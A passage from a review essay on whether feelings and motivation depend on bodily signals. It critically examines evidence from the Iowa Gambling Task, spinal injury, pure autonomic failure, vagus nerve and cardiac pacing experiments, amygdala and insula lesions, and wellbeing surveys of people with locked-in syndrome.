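|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, averaging $250 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, averaging $50 | $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | $250 | +$250 |

On average, ten cards from deck B win $1,000 (10 × $100) and lose $1,250, a net loss of $250, or $25 a card. Ten cards from deck D win $500 (10 × $50) and lose $250, a net gain of $250, or $25 a card. To do well, the player has to give up deck B's larger wins.

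The bad decks look better at the start. Deck B has no penalty in its first nine cards, so a player who keeps drawing from it is $900 ahead before the tenth card wipes out the profit.

Healthy people usually learn to prefer decks C and D. In the first study, six patients with damage that included the ventromedial prefrontal cortex kept choosing the bad decks to the end. The Iowa researchers then recorded skin conductance in seven such patients and 12 healthy people. After some experience of the game, the healthy players began to sweat more just before drawing from a bad deck. The patients sweated when they won or lost, but not in anticipation. The researchers took the anticipatory sweating as a sign of a somatic marker, and its absence as the reason the patients played badly.

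### The card game after a neck injury

The hypothesis seems to predict that people with neck injuries will also play badly, because much of the feedback from their bodies no longer reaches the brain. In *Decision making in patients with spinal cord damage*, North and O'Carroll (2001) gave the task to 20 people with complete injuries at C6 and 20 healthy people of similar age, sex and education. The groups did not differ significantly in which decks they chose or how much money they finished with.

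A complete injury at C6 normally stops the brain from making the palms sweat, so most of these patients probably could not have produced the response that the Iowa researchers had recorded as a marker. They still learned to avoid the bad decks, which is awkward for the Iowa interpretation in particular.

North and O'Carroll drew the milder conclusion that signals through the vagus nerve, other nerves outside the spinal cord and the bloodstream may matter at least as much as signals through the cord. Dunn and colleagues add that patients may rely more on the as-if loop as they adapt to the injury. They suggest testing people soon after the injury, before this happens. That would be worth trying, but people who have just broken their necks are in shock, in pain and on strong drugs, any of which could make them play worse.

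The study was also too small to rule out a moderate impairment. With 20 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was at least about 0.9 standard deviations. Healthy players also vary a lot, and about one in five draws more from the bad decks than from the good ones. A healthy control group that happened to play poorly could hide a real deficit in the patients.

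Reduced feedback clearly seemed to impair players in only one study, and the impairment was mild. The players were 20 people with peripheral neuropathy, a disease of the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord. The result is hard to judge because the Iowa laboratory had published it only in conference abstracts when Dunn and colleagues reviewed it.

### Do players need a gut feeling?

Patients could also have played well because the game doesn't require gut feelings. The Iowa researchers believed that healthy players start to favour the good decks before they know which ones are good. They had tested this by stopping the game every ten cards and asking players what they knew and how they felt about it. But people may not mention a suspicion they are unsure about when the questions are that vague.

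Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, asked 20 students much more specific questions after the first 20 cards and then after every ten. The students rated each deck, estimated its average result, and said which deck they would pick if they could use only one from then on. From the first set of questions onwards, most could name one of the two decks that had paid best so far. They were better at naming good decks than at choosing them, perhaps because some were still exploring. When students chose well, they could nearly always give reasons that justified the choice. Another 20 students, who were asked the original vague questions, played about equally well, so the specific questions had probably not taught the first group how to play.

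Conscious knowledge could therefore explain good play, although Maia and McClelland did not show that it guided the students' choices. They also did not record skin conductance, so a bodily signal might still have come first. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, checked this in 32 people. After about 40 cards, most knew enough to choose well. Before that, their sweating in anticipation of a card did not differ between good and bad decks. Their sweating after a penalty did differ, but only in those who showed knowledge of the decks at some point in the game. A strong reaction to losing $1,250 may help people learn which deck to avoid, or it may just show that they were paying attention.

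It is also unclear what the anticipatory sweating means. In a variant of the task where the good decks had the larger wins and losses, players sweated more before drawing from the good decks but still preferred them, so they seem to have been reacting to the size of the stakes. In another experiment, with 96 students, only the best third sweated more before choosing a bad deck, although the middle third also learned to play well. Drucaroff, Kievit and colleagues found a link between bodily arousal at rest and good play in *Higher Autonomic Activation Predicts Better Performance in Iowa Gambling Task*, but they studied only 18 healthy people, and a correlation cannot show that the arousal helped.

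Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that their theory is about emotional signals, whether or not the player is conscious of them or of the facts. They noted that some patients with frontal damage could say which decks were bad but kept choosing them. So knowledge isn't always enough to choose well, and they think these patients lack the somatic marker.

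This is their best argument, but there is another plausible explanation. The bad decks are better at first, so players have to abandon a habit that was working, which people with this kind of brain damage find difficult even in very simple games. When the neuroscientists Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start, such patients played about as well as healthy people. Bechara and colleagues answer that breaking a habit requires a "stop" signal, and that this signal is a somatic marker. They may be right, but the card game doesn't show that the signal comes from the body rather than the brain.

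The criticism also weakens the evidence from spinal patients. If people can win by keeping rough track of their losses, North and O'Carroll's patients could have done so too. Their normal scores are therefore weak evidence about decisions that can't be reasoned out, such as whom to marry. The study still counts against the claim that people need feedback through the spinal cord to make sensible choices about risk.

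### Pure autonomic failure

Pure autonomic failure provides a different test. In this rare disease, the autonomic nerves outside the brain and spinal cord degenerate, usually from middle age onwards. The heart, blood vessels and sweat glands then respond poorly or not at all to signals from the brain, and blood pressure drops when the person stands up. But patients can still walk and feel their skin and muscles. Changes in their emotions are therefore easier to interpret than those after a spinal injury, which may be reactions to paralysis.

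Critchley and colleagues, in *Neuroanatomical basis for first- and second-order representations of bodily states* (2001), scanned patients' brains during tasks that normally raise heart rate and blood pressure, including mental arithmetic and squeezing with the hand. Activity in the upper back part of the pons, in the brainstem, differed from that of healthy people whatever the task. In the cingulate cortex and the medial parietal cortex, which lie on the inner surfaces of the two halves of the brain, the difference depended on the task. The researchers had predicted this pattern because they thought that the brainstem regulates the body automatically, while the higher regions track how the body's state changes with the situation. The patients also had subtle impairments in their emotional responses.

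These results suggest that the brain registers when bodily reactions are absent, and they fit the idea that such reactions contribute to emotion. The contribution seems small, though, since patients whose bodies barely reacted had only subtle impairments.

In *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback* (2004), Heims and colleagues report that such patients did as well as healthy people on the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game, and on tests of recognising emotions in faces, working out what others think, and social understanding. According to Dunn and colleagues, the six patients who played the card game chose from the good decks more often than the comparison group did. A deficit can go undetected in a small sample, but patients who have one are unlikely to show a significant advantage.

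The patients scored lower on only one test, which asked them to attribute emotions. Heims and colleagues suggest this test may depend more than the others on people's own feelings. The deficit was not specific to any one emotion, and they say it needs further validation. One low score among several tests could easily be due to chance.

Low blood pressure might also explain impaired thinking in people who lack normal bodily feedback. Heims, Martin and colleagues (2006), in *Cognitive functioning in orthostatic hypotension due to pure autonomic failure*, found a range of cognitive problems in people with the disease, and suspected that too little blood was reaching the brain. Similarly, Pecchinenda and colleagues describe a patient with a neck injury whose blood pressure fell quickly during an arithmetic test, and who answered more slowly and made more mistakes. In both conditions, thinking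 may suffer because the brain gets too little blood, rather than because people can't feel their own bodily reactions.

The disease may not stay confined to the nerves outside the brain. Alnasser Alsukhni, Vichayanrat and colleagues note in *Abnormal dopamine transporter imaging in pure autonomic failure* that some patients later develop signs of a wider brain disorder. These complications make it less certain that lost bodily feedback caused the deficits, but they make the normal scores more impressive, because patients achieved them despite the complications.

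### Does it help to fall ill late in life?

Heims and colleagues offer an explanation in which the body would still play a role. Their patients had normal bodily reactions for decades before they fell ill. By then they had learned how to behave towards other people, and their brains may have been able to represent the old reactions without the body producing them. A child who never had these reactions might not learn the same behaviour, which is a version of the developmental claim about bodily feedback.

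The explanation works well for social behaviour. Someone who has spent 50 years learning not to insult his neighbours doesn't need to feel his heart race to avoid doing it. It works less well for the card game, because the decks were new to the patients, who had to learn which ones were dangerous after their autonomic nerves had failed. To explain this learning, the as-if loop would have to attach old bodily reactions to new events, and so take over much of the role that Damasio originally gave to the body.

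The as-if loop may also have been damaged. Brain scans of 15 patients with pure autonomic failure showed less grey matter in the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, two regions thought to represent the body. The Iowa neuroscientist Antoine Bechara has suggested that the brain uses the real body when outcomes are uncertain and the as-if loop when they are predictable. If so, patients with the condition should have done badly on a game designed to be uncertain. A defender of the theory can still argue that feedback from muscles and skin was enough. But the six patients played better than average, which is hard to reconcile with any theory that gives the autonomic nerves a large role in such choices.

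A fair test of the developmental claim would need people who have lacked these reactions since birth or early childhood. Neither North and O'Carroll nor Heims and colleagues tested such a group.

### Hunger, thirst and the gut

Hunger and thirst, unlike a choice between decks of cards, exist to meet the body's needs. Some people with high spinal injuries have trouble feeling either, although the vagus nerve and the bloodstream still carry many of these signals to the brain. They can eat by the clock, so eating normally after an injury does not show that someone feels normal hunger.

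Much of the vagus nerve's signalling to the brain about food indicates fullness. *Vagus nerve stimulation boosts the drive to work for rewards* (Neuser, Teckentrup et al., 2020) notes that rats still stop eating when full after the connections between the brainstem and the higher parts of the brain are cut. Long-term stimulation of the nerve reduces body weight in animals and people. One might therefore expect animals without the nerve to eat more and want food more.

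Experiments on mice had different results. In *The gut-brain vagal axis governs mesolimbic dopamine dynamics and reward events*, Onimus, Arrivet and colleagues (2026) cut the vagus nerve below the diaphragm, which disconnects it from the gut but not from the heart or lungs. These mice and others given a sham operation ate similar amounts of ordinary food, weighed about the same, and had the same preferences when they could choose between plain, fatty and sugary food.

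The groups differed when food took more effort to earn. Fourteen mice from each group learned to press a lever for tasty food. When one press earned a reward, the groups did about equally well. When each reward took five presses, the mice without the nerve earned fewer rewards. When the number of presses required kept rising, they pressed less and again earned fewer rewards. They could tell the working lever from a dummy one as well as the other mice, so they had learned the task. They seem to have liked the food as much as the other mice did but been less willing to work for it.

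The loss extended beyond food. Mice normally come to prefer a place where they have used a running wheel, but those without the nerve did not, although they had run just as much. They also formed no significant preference for a place where they had received cocaine. Cocaine acts directly on the brain, so being unable to sense what was in their stomachs can't explain this result.

Onimus and colleagues traced the effect to dopamine, a chemical messenger that helps to drive the pursuit of rewards. In the mice without the nerve, dopamine cells in the midbrain had a lower baseline firing rate. When the researchers pumped sugar and fat straight into the stomach, bypassing taste, dopamine rose in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, but only if the nerve was intact. The same volume of water had no effect, so the signal came from the nutrients rather than from a full stomach. The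 higher of two doses of amphetamine, which forces dopamine out of nerve cells, created a normal place preference even without the nerve. The vagus therefore seems to adjust how strongly the reward system responds, but the system can still work without it.

Stimulating the nerve has roughly the opposite effect. In 2018, Wenfei Han and colleagues used light to activate sensory neurons of the vagus that serve the upper gut in mice. *Gut-to-brain interoceptive pathways in emotion-related behaviors* (Otsuki, Ichiki and Terunuma, 2026) reports that the mice worked to switch on this stimulation and came to prefer the place where they received it, and that dopamine signalling increased in the dorsal striatum, which helps to invigorate action. Only neurons on the right side of the body produced these effects, although those on the left served the same organ.

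Signals from the gut can also make animals more cautious. Rats became less wary of open spaces and unfamiliar food after surgeons cut the vagal nerves that carry these signals. Activating neurons from the stomach and duodenum made animals more anxious. An animal without these signals may therefore work less for what it wants but also be less cautious.

Otsuki and colleagues advise caution about all such experiments. Cutting the vagus also removes the brain's commands to the gut, which might change digestion or comfort, and an animal may press a lever less because it feels ill. Onimus and colleagues found normal movement and only small changes in body fat and energy use, which makes illness a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

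### Can the vagus nerve change human drive?

In people, researchers can stimulate a branch of the vagus nerve through the skin of the ear. Neuser and colleagues stimulated the left or right ear of 81 volunteers in one session and gave them sham stimulation in another. The volunteers earned food or money for as long as they kept a ball above a line on a screen by pressing a button quickly. The researchers measured how fast people built up their effort and how well they sustained it.

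With real stimulation, people built up their effort about 5% faster. That is a small change, but even a tenfold larger reward sped them up by only about 10%. The study did not settle whether stimulation also helped people to keep going. Stimulation on the left side worked better for food than for money, while stimulation on the right worked about equally for both.

Their ratings of how much they wanted each reward and how hard they had worked did not change. So a signal from the body can alter what people do without altering what they say they feel. If losing such a signal can also do this, a patient who reports normal feelings might still have lost some drive without noticing. But stimulating a nerve in healthy people can't show what happens when its normal signals are missing.

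The effect on decisions is less clear. Patients who already had vagus nerve stimulators for epilepsy played the Iowa Gambling Task twice, once with the device secretly switched on. Their choices improved during the game with stimulation and worsened without it. But their early choices were worse with stimulation, and their overall scores did not differ.

### Choosing and making an effort

The ability to choose well between options is the most robust form of motivation in these studies. People with complete spinal cord injuries in the neck and people with pure autonomic failure both learned to give up large immediate wins for a better result over the whole game. The two conditions remove different signals, so it is unlikely that either group did well only because a single route survived. Liking also seems fairly robust, at least in mice, which kept their food preferences without vagal signals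 from the gut.

Effort seems to depend more on the body, but the good evidence for this comes from animals. The card game could not have revealed a loss of effort in patients, because drawing from a good deck takes no more effort than drawing from a bad one. Standard cognitive tests do not reliably detect apathy, a loss of goal-directed activity, according to *Apathy symptoms modulate motivational decision making on the Iowa gambling task*. A patient could therefore reason normally in the laboratory and still struggle to start anything at home.

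Spinal patients are also poor subjects for testing whether drive depends on the gut, because they still have the nerve that mattered in the mice. Their loss of sexual drive is not good evidence either, since it could come from genital numbness or changed relationships. People with pure autonomic failure could do the button-pressing task without much difficulty, and researchers could compare them with people who have equally low blood pressure for other reasons. If the people with autonomic failure made less effort for the same reward, that would be the first good evidence that human drive, and not just the accompanying feeling, depends on the body's reactions.

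## What happens to feelings when signals from the body are changed directly?

A spinal injury cuts many signals at once and also causes paralysis, pain and grief, so it makes a poor experiment. Researchers can learn more by changing one signal on purpose, for example by speeding up the heart or raising the carbon dioxide in the blood, and checking for fear. Such experiments give good evidence that bodily signals can strengthen fear and, in some people, trigger it. They are weaker evidence about whether fear depends on those signals, because nearly all of the experiments add a signal rather than remove one.

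### Racing hearts in mice

Hsueh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state*, made the hearts of mice race without frightening them first. They used a virus to add a light-sensitive protein to the heart muscle, and fitted each mouse with a vest that held a small lamp. Each flash passed through the skin of the chest and triggered a heartbeat. The lamp drove the heart at 900 beats a minute for half a second in every two seconds. A rate of 660 is within the normal range for a mouse. Control mice had the same vest and flashes but not the protein.

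The racing heart by itself did not seem to bother the mice. When the lamp flashed in only one half of a box, they spent as much time in that half as in the other.

A racing heart did change the mice's behaviour in places that mice find dangerous. On a raised maze with both exposed and walled arms, mice with racing hearts ventured less onto the exposed ones. In another test, thirsty mice pressed a lever for water. The racing heart made no difference while the lever was safe. When one press in ten brought a mild shock instead of water, the control mice kept pressing as before, but the mice with racing hearts slowed down, and three of the eight gave up before the end. Control mice slowed down only when the risk of a shock rose to 30%. The racing heart seems to have made the mice treat a small risk like a larger one.

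This experiment is good evidence for the amplifier claim, at least for cautious behaviour. It fits Schachter and Singer's theory well, because the same arousal had different effects in safe and risky settings. The experiment doesn't test the necessity claim. The control mice became cautious without the lamp, but their own hearts may have sped up, and the lamp could not slow a heart.

Hsueh and colleagues also looked for the part of the brain that links the heart to the behaviour. A racing heart increased activity in the insula, the prefrontal cortex and the brainstem. They then quietened the back part of the insula while the heart raced. All six mice finished the lever task despite the shocks, compared with one of six whose insula was working normally. Quietening the prefrontal cortex did not help. Quietening the insula did not make mice with normal heartbeats bolder, even when the risk of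 a shock was 30%. The extra caution from a racing heart therefore depends on this part of the insula, but ordinary caution doesn't seem to.

The artificial timing of the beats can't explain the result, because irregular pacing at 660 beats a minute had no effect. The researchers knew which mice had the protein, but software tracked the animals' movements in the mazes. The larger uncertainty is whether the mice felt more afraid or only acted more carefully, since they can't report what they feel. Angell and Perry raised the same problem about Sherrington's dogs.

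### Panic without a working amygdala

Breathing carbon dioxide reliably causes fear, and people can describe that fear. In *Carbon Dioxide Inhalation Induces Dose-Dependent and Age-Related Negative Affectivity* (Griez, Colasanti and colleagues, 2007), 64 healthy people breathed air with 0, 9, 17.5 or 35% carbon dioxide. Neither the volunteers nor the staff knew which mixture was which. The more carbon dioxide the air contained, the more the volunteers reported unpleasant feelings like those of a panic attack.

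Justin Feinstein and his colleagues gave the strongest mixture to three women with Urbach-Wiethe disease. This rare condition had extensively damaged their amygdalas, which are deep in the brain and help to set off fear. According to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013), one of the women, known as SM, had not felt terror since adolescence. Snakes, horror films and a robbery at knifepoint had not frightened her. Within seconds of breathing the gas, she was crying for help. All three women gasped, tried to tear off their masks and later described a panic that was new to them.

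The women showed no fear before the test, whereas many of the 12 healthy participants began to sweat and their hearts sped up as they waited. The amygdala therefore seems to matter more for fear of something outside the body than for fear that starts inside it.

All three patients panicked, but only three of the 12 healthy participants did, so the researchers suggested that the amygdala normally restrains panic. This is possible, but there is little evidence for it. If amygdala damage made no difference, there would be about a 4% chance that all three patients were among the six people who panicked. Two of the patients were identical twins, so both might have been prone to panic for other reasons.

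Carbon dioxide is hard to use as a test of bodily theories because it stimulates the airways, the sensors in the large arteries and, directly, cells in the brainstem. The panic shows that a chemical change in the blood can cause intense fear without a working amygdala, but not that feedback from a pounding heart was responsible. The anatomy suggests that someone with a complete spinal cord injury in the neck could panic in the same way, because the blood and the cranial nerves would still carry signals to the brain.

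The review *Carbon Dioxide Inhalation* reports that most people with panic disorder have a full panic attack when they inhale the gas in tests, while healthy people rarely do. So the signal alone is not enough to cause a panic attack, and its effect depends on the person.

### Drugs that excite or calm the heart

Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues (2016), in *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions*, tried to separate the effects of the heart from those of blood chemistry. They injected the twins from the carbon dioxide study, then aged 39, with isoproterenol, a drug that speeds up the heart as adrenaline does but acts mainly outside the brain. Each twin received a tiny dose, then salt water, then a large dose, without knowing which was which.

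The large dose made both twins anxious and gave one of them, B. G., a panic attack. Salt water had no such effect, and neither twin became angrier, happier or more disgusted. Four of 15 healthy women panicked on the same dose. The other 11, like most of Marañón's patients, had bodily arousal without full panic.

The twins' hearts responded normally to the drug, but they differed in how well they sensed its effects. B. G. rated her breathlessness 10 out of 10. Her sister, A. M., rated hers 0, although all the healthy women felt at least some breathlessness. In a second experiment, participants turned a dial to show how strongly they felt their heartbeat and breathing. Most healthy women noticed a change at a quarter of the dose that either twin needed, and A. M.'s dial ratings followed her heart rate poorly.

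A. M. had panicked after breathing carbon dioxide, which made her feel very breathless. So she panicked when she felt short of breath but not when she felt nothing, as the amplifier claim predicts. But this evidence comes from one woman on two occasions, and carbon dioxide causes panic more often than isoproterenol does. Khalsa and colleagues also note that the disease had probably spared part of each twin's amygdala, and that the drug may have stimulated sensory nerves directly.

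A drug that calms the heart would be a better test of necessity, because it removes a signal. Propranolol, a beta-blocker, blocks the receptors that isoproterenol stimulates, so the heart responds less to adrenaline. Hsueh and colleagues note that propranolol tends to reduce anxiety, as does clonidine, another drug that lowers blood pressure. Calcium-channel blockers also lower blood pressure but tend to leave anxiety unchanged. Propranolol and clonidine both enter the brain and may reduce anxiety there, so their effects don't show that calming the heart reduces anxiety. Researchers could compare propranolol with a beta-blocker that mostly stays out of the brain. If both drugs reduced anxiety equally, their effect on the heart would be the more likely explanation.

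### Damage to the areas that receive the signals

Some patients have healthy bodies that still send signals, but have lost the parts of the brain that normally receive them. Studying these patients can show whether feeling depends on a particular brain region, which is a different question from whether it depends on the body.

The insula played a role in the mouse experiment, but Damasio's patient still had feelings after encephalitis destroyed the patient's insula. Damasio, Damasio and Tranel (2013) suggest in *Persistence of Feelings and Sentience after Bilateral Damage of the Insula* that the cortex mainly connects basic feelings with decisions and imagination.

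Another Iowa patient, Roger, lost both amygdalae and nearly all of his insula and anterior cingulate cortex to encephalitis at age 28. When researchers put his hand in ice water, he found the pain extreme and pulled it out after 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for healthy men. *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula* (Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues, 2012) reports that he also remained self-aware.

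Roger could even feel his own heartbeat, apparently through his skin. Nicholson's *Hearing Our Heartbeats* describes how researchers injected Roger and 11 healthy men with a synthetic form of adrenaline, which raised their pulses by 25 beats a minute. Roger felt his heart as clearly as the others did, though slightly later. The researchers suspected that he was feeling it beat against his chest wall, so they numbed patches of his skin and repeated the injection. The healthy men still felt their hearts, but Roger no longer did.

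People can therefore feel their heartbeat through at least two routes. One involves the insula, and the other runs from the skin to the somatosensory cortex, which maps touch on the body's surface. A complete injury in the neck damages both routes because it numbs most of the chest and cuts the spinal nerves from the heart. This may help to explain why Montoya and Schandry's patients were poor at sensing their heartbeats.

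Feelings that survive may still be weaker. Terasawa, Kurosaki and colleagues (2015), in *Attenuated sensitivity to the emotions of others by insular lesion*, tested three men with damage to the right insula and nearby areas. The men looked at faces that ranged in ten steps from almost neutral to fully emotional. Healthy men recognised anger at about step 3.6 on average, and the patients at 4.5, 5.5 and 5.5. The patients recognised happiness normally. With only three patients, few of these differences were statistically significant, and this test measured how well the men recognised emotions in others, not how strongly they felt them.

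Their everyday lives are more striking. One of the men said he never felt anxious about anything and could not understand people who did. Another had four heart attacks in four years, yet he trained for a marathon and cycled through Japan alone, hardly feeling at risk. Roger also seldom worries, and his family says he is always happy. But all four men also had damage in or near the frontal lobes, and such damage can make people indifferent to risk without changing how they sense their bodies.

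Terasawa and colleagues also cite a study in which patients with insula damage found emotional pictures less arousing, whether the pictures were pleasant or not. Together with the mouse experiment, this makes it plausible that the insula adds to the strength of some emotions, but the cases from Iowa make it very unlikely that all feeling depends on it.

### Backup routes in the brain

Researchers disagree about why feeling survives such damage. Damasio thinks the brainstem was producing the basic feelings all along, and Roger's brainstem was largely intact. Khalsa and colleagues also think brainstem regions and the hypothalamus probably contributed to the twins' fear.

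Barrett explains Roger's case differently on the website for her book, How Emotions Are Made. She says that the regions he lost normally predict the body's state and send those predictions to the middle and back of the insula, and that other parts of his brain have taken over that job. This is hard to reconcile with his scans, because the encephalitis destroyed almost all of the insula, including the area that should receive the predictions. She could reply that another area has taken over that role too, but then it is hard to say what damage would count against her theory.

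Testing patients soon after the damage could help decide between these explanations. If other regions have to learn to produce feelings, feeling should be poor at first and recover over months, whereas basic feelings should never disappear if the brainstem was producing them from the start. Roger came to the Iowa laboratory 14 years after his illness, too late to show which had happened. Early testing would be difficult because people in the first weeks of encephalitis are very ill and confused.

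Damage to parts of the forebrain may make some bodily signals more upsetting. In the overview *Sensing and feeling*, Poerio and colleagues describe a study of 20 patients with damage to the frontal or temporal lobes, the insula or the basal ganglia, and 20 healthy people. When asked to breathe in time with a signal on a screen, the patients were more anxious than the healthy participants, especially when the breathing was fast or irregular. They were also more anxious when they only had to turn a dial, so the difficulty of the tasks may explain part of the difference.

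### Do people who sense their bodies better feel more?

Many studies besides Montoya and Schandry's have linked accurate sensing of the heartbeat to stronger emotion. In *Interoceptive attention and mood in daily life*, Poerio, Klabunde and colleagues (2024) explain why this evidence is less convincing than it looks.

Most of the evidence comes from two tests. In heartbeat counting, people silently count their heartbeats for a set time without taking their pulse. In heartbeat detection, they judge whether signals such as tones coincide with their heartbeats. The counting test is easier to run, but people can do well on it without feeling any heartbeats. Suppose someone's heart beats 42 times in 35 seconds. If she feels none of the beats and counts the seconds instead, she will answer 35 and be wrong by only 17%. Someone who reports only the few beats he can feel will score much worse.

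Two of the patients with insula damage did the heartbeat-counting test, with errors of 67% and 99%. They may have sensed their hearts poorly, or they may have been less willing to guess. Terasawa and colleagues also had them estimate lengths of time, which helps to identify people who do well on the test by counting seconds. Khalsa and colleagues' dial is a better measure because people had to notice changes after injections of unknown strength, so knowing their usual pulse didn't help.

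The findings are also inconsistent. Men tend to do better than women on tests of heartbeat accuracy but worse on tests of emotional processing. One study found that heartbeat detection was related to people's emotions in daily life, but another that used heartbeat counting did not find this. Nearly all of these studies measured one organ on one occasion. Even a reliable correlation could arise because emotional people have stronger heartbeats, which are easier to feel.

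Poerio and colleagues measured attention to the body instead, in the study that prompted people ten times a day. Across 4,041 reports, the 107 volunteers were attending to any given bodily signal about 20% of the time, compared with 83% for sounds. People who often attended to their bodies in daily life also described themselves as generally attentive to their bodies, but not as especially accurate at sensing them. So accuracy, which most laboratory studies measure, may not be what connects the body with mood. The link between attention and bad moods is partly a result of the questions, though, because the list of 21 sensations included pain, hunger and thirst, which are already unpleasant.

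### Silence and false alarms

A misleading signal from the body seems to disturb people more than the loss of an accurate one. Many people with complete spinal cord injuries in the neck report emotions of normal strength, and people with pure autonomic failure have only subtle emotional changes. By contrast, one breath of carbon dioxide made three women think they were about to die.

A false alarm here is a bodily state that normally means danger but has some other cause. The nerves may signal that state correctly. The mouse's heart really is racing, but because of a lamp rather than a predator. An implanted device might instead mislead the brain by adding a beat that is not the heart's own. The British Psychological Society describes a man, C. S., with an artificial heart pump, who did well on tests of intelligence, language and memory but had subtle social and emotional difficulties. The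 researchers suspected that the pump had disturbed his sense of his heartbeat, but he was also anxious, which could explain the same results.

Prediction theories suggest why losing signals from the body might do less harm than changing them. The brain may learn to give little weight to the absence of signals from the chest, but a strong signal from a nerve that has always been reliable is harder to ignore. Suffocation also kills within minutes, so waiting for more evidence before reacting would be dangerous.

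The comparison is not fair, however, because most of the spinal patients had months or years to adapt, while the gas and the drugs act within seconds. The doses are also extreme, and milder or repeated false signals may have little effect. Mice whose hearts were paced for an hour every other day for two weeks were no more anxious afterwards than the controls. Panic is also easy to notice, whereas most of the laboratory studies could fail to detect a one-quarter reduction in a patient's fear.

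A lack of bodily signals can be harmful without being unpleasant. Hohmann's patient C. N. felt no fear of the burning cigarette in his bed, and the man who trained for a marathon after his heart attacks was apparently untroubled. Ratings of distress would not reveal either danger. To compare missing signals with false alarms properly, researchers could block the heart's signals in some animals and speed up the heart in others, for the same number of days. They would need to count the risks the animals take as well as the ones they avoid, because a mouse that has lost a useful fear may look calm.

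## How good is life with locked-in syndrome, according to the people who live it?

When researchers ask people with locked-in syndrome (LIS) about their lives, a majority usually rate them as fairly good. Healthy people tend to imagine the condition as unbearable. Undark's *Locked-in Syndrome and the Misplaced Presumption of Misery* describes a survey of more than 3,000 healthy people, over half of whom would not want doctors to keep them alive in that state. Many people with LIS never answered the researchers' questions, so it is uncertain how far the ratings apply to everyone with the condition. The ratings also measure subjective wellbeing, so a high one does not show that someone feels fear, joy or anger as strongly as before.

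### The French survey

The best-known figures come from Bruno and colleagues, who wrote in January 2008 to 168 people with locked-in syndrome in a French patients' association. Ninety-one replied, and 65 gave complete enough answers to analyse. All 65 had had a brainstem stroke between one and 28 years earlier. The researchers classed 47 of them (72%) as happy and 18 (28%) as unhappy.

The French survey used the Anamnestic Comparative Self-Assessment (ACSA). People first recall the best and worst periods of their lives, which become +5 and −5 on the scale. They then rate their satisfaction "these days" against those two memories (wording from the World Database of Happiness' *Measures of Happiness*). Respondents in the French survey had to choose a best period from before LIS, but the worst could come from any time. The personal memories are meant to keep patients from comparing themselves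 with other patients, or answering that life is good "under the circumstances", as they might with an ordinary question about life satisfaction.

The memories can also distort the score. Suppose the worst period of a man's life was his first month with LIS, when he could hear the doctors but could not signal that he was awake. That month becomes −5, so almost any later improvement raises his rating. But people with paraplegia seem to remember their earlier lives as happier than other people remember theirs. If people with LIS do the same, their present lives will score lower by comparison. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

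Bruno and colleagues counted a score of zero as happy, although it means only that life is halfway between a person's best and worst periods. According to news coverage of the survey, quoted by the philosopher Julian Savulescu in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Ethical Lessons From Locked-In Syndrome*, 17 patients rated their lives at or near their best and another 21 gave lower positive scores. The other nine counted as happy presumably answered zero. So 38 of the 65 (58%) rated their lives as better than halfway.

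Even healthy people don't score very high on this scale. Healthy Germans averaged 1.43 and healthy Poles 1.24 in Ciećwierska, Lulé and colleagues' *Religiosity in patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* (2023). The happy group in France had a median of +3, so many of them rated their lives higher than a typical healthy person does. The unhappy group had a median of −4, close to the worst time they could remember, so an average for the whole sample would hide the difference between the groups.

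Happy and unhappy respondents did not differ in income, education, religion or whether they lived with a partner. When the researchers analysed several factors together, three were linked to happiness: more years with LIS, no anxiety, and recovering some speech. All the factors they measured explained only 38% of the variation in wellbeing.

Most of the sample had recovered some speech or limb movement. Given the link between speech and happiness, a sample of people who could only blink might well have included fewer happy people.

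About half of the 65 nonetheless reported severe restrictions in returning to normal living, and only 21% spent most of the day on activities they considered important. But 82% were comfortable with their personal relationships.

### The people who did not answer

The survey has no usable rating from 103 of the 168 people invited. The number of happy people among the 168 could therefore be anywhere from 47 (28%), if all 103 were unhappy, to 150 (89%), if all 103 were happy. Neither extreme is likely, but the replies alone can't rule either out. For a majority of the 168 to be happy, at least 38 of the missing 103 (37%) would have to be.

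That may be true, but there are reasons to think the missing people were worse off. The 26 who replied without completing the wellbeing questions had more pain and less education than the rest, and both are associated with lower satisfaction. People who join a patients' association are also likely to be medically stable and to have someone helping them. Outside France, many people with LIS get much poorer care.

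Savulescu adds that a survey can't include anyone who is unable to communicate. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study published in BMJ Open*, the neuroscientist Adrian Owen said that outsiders should not presume to know what such conditions are like, and applied this to patients whom doctors wrongly believe to be vegetative. That caution is reasonable, but for the same reason we shouldn't assume that people who can't answer are as content as those who can.

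### Happy people who don't want resuscitation

58% of the French respondents did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped. About half of the happy group wanted resuscitation, compared with 14% of the unhappy group. Yet only four of the 59 people who answered a question about euthanasia (7%) wanted it at the time. Euthanasia was illegal in France, which may have affected their answers.

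A person can refuse resuscitation without wanting to die. She may enjoy her life but not want to risk more brain damage, or may think a sudden death would be better than a slow one. Still, Bruno and colleagues accept that the refusals make the happy group's reports of happiness harder to interpret. Someone who rates her life at +3 doesn't necessarily want to live as long as possible.

### Six years later

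*Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) reports whether people's ratings of their lives changed over six years. The researchers sent questionnaires to 197 people in 2007, and 67 replied. In 2013 they sent questionnaires to those 67 again, and 39 replied. Only 30 people rated their lives on the ACSA both times. Of these, 21 gave the same rating or a higher one the second time, and nine gave a lower one.

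The median rating rose from 1.5 among the 46 people who gave one in 2007 to 3.0 among the 39 who replied in 2013. This is not good evidence of improvement, because the two groups only partly overlapped and the change was not statistically significant. Only 30 people gave both ratings, 15% of those the researchers first contacted. Rousseau and colleagues suggest that people in worse health, or with more trouble communicating, may have been more likely to drop out.

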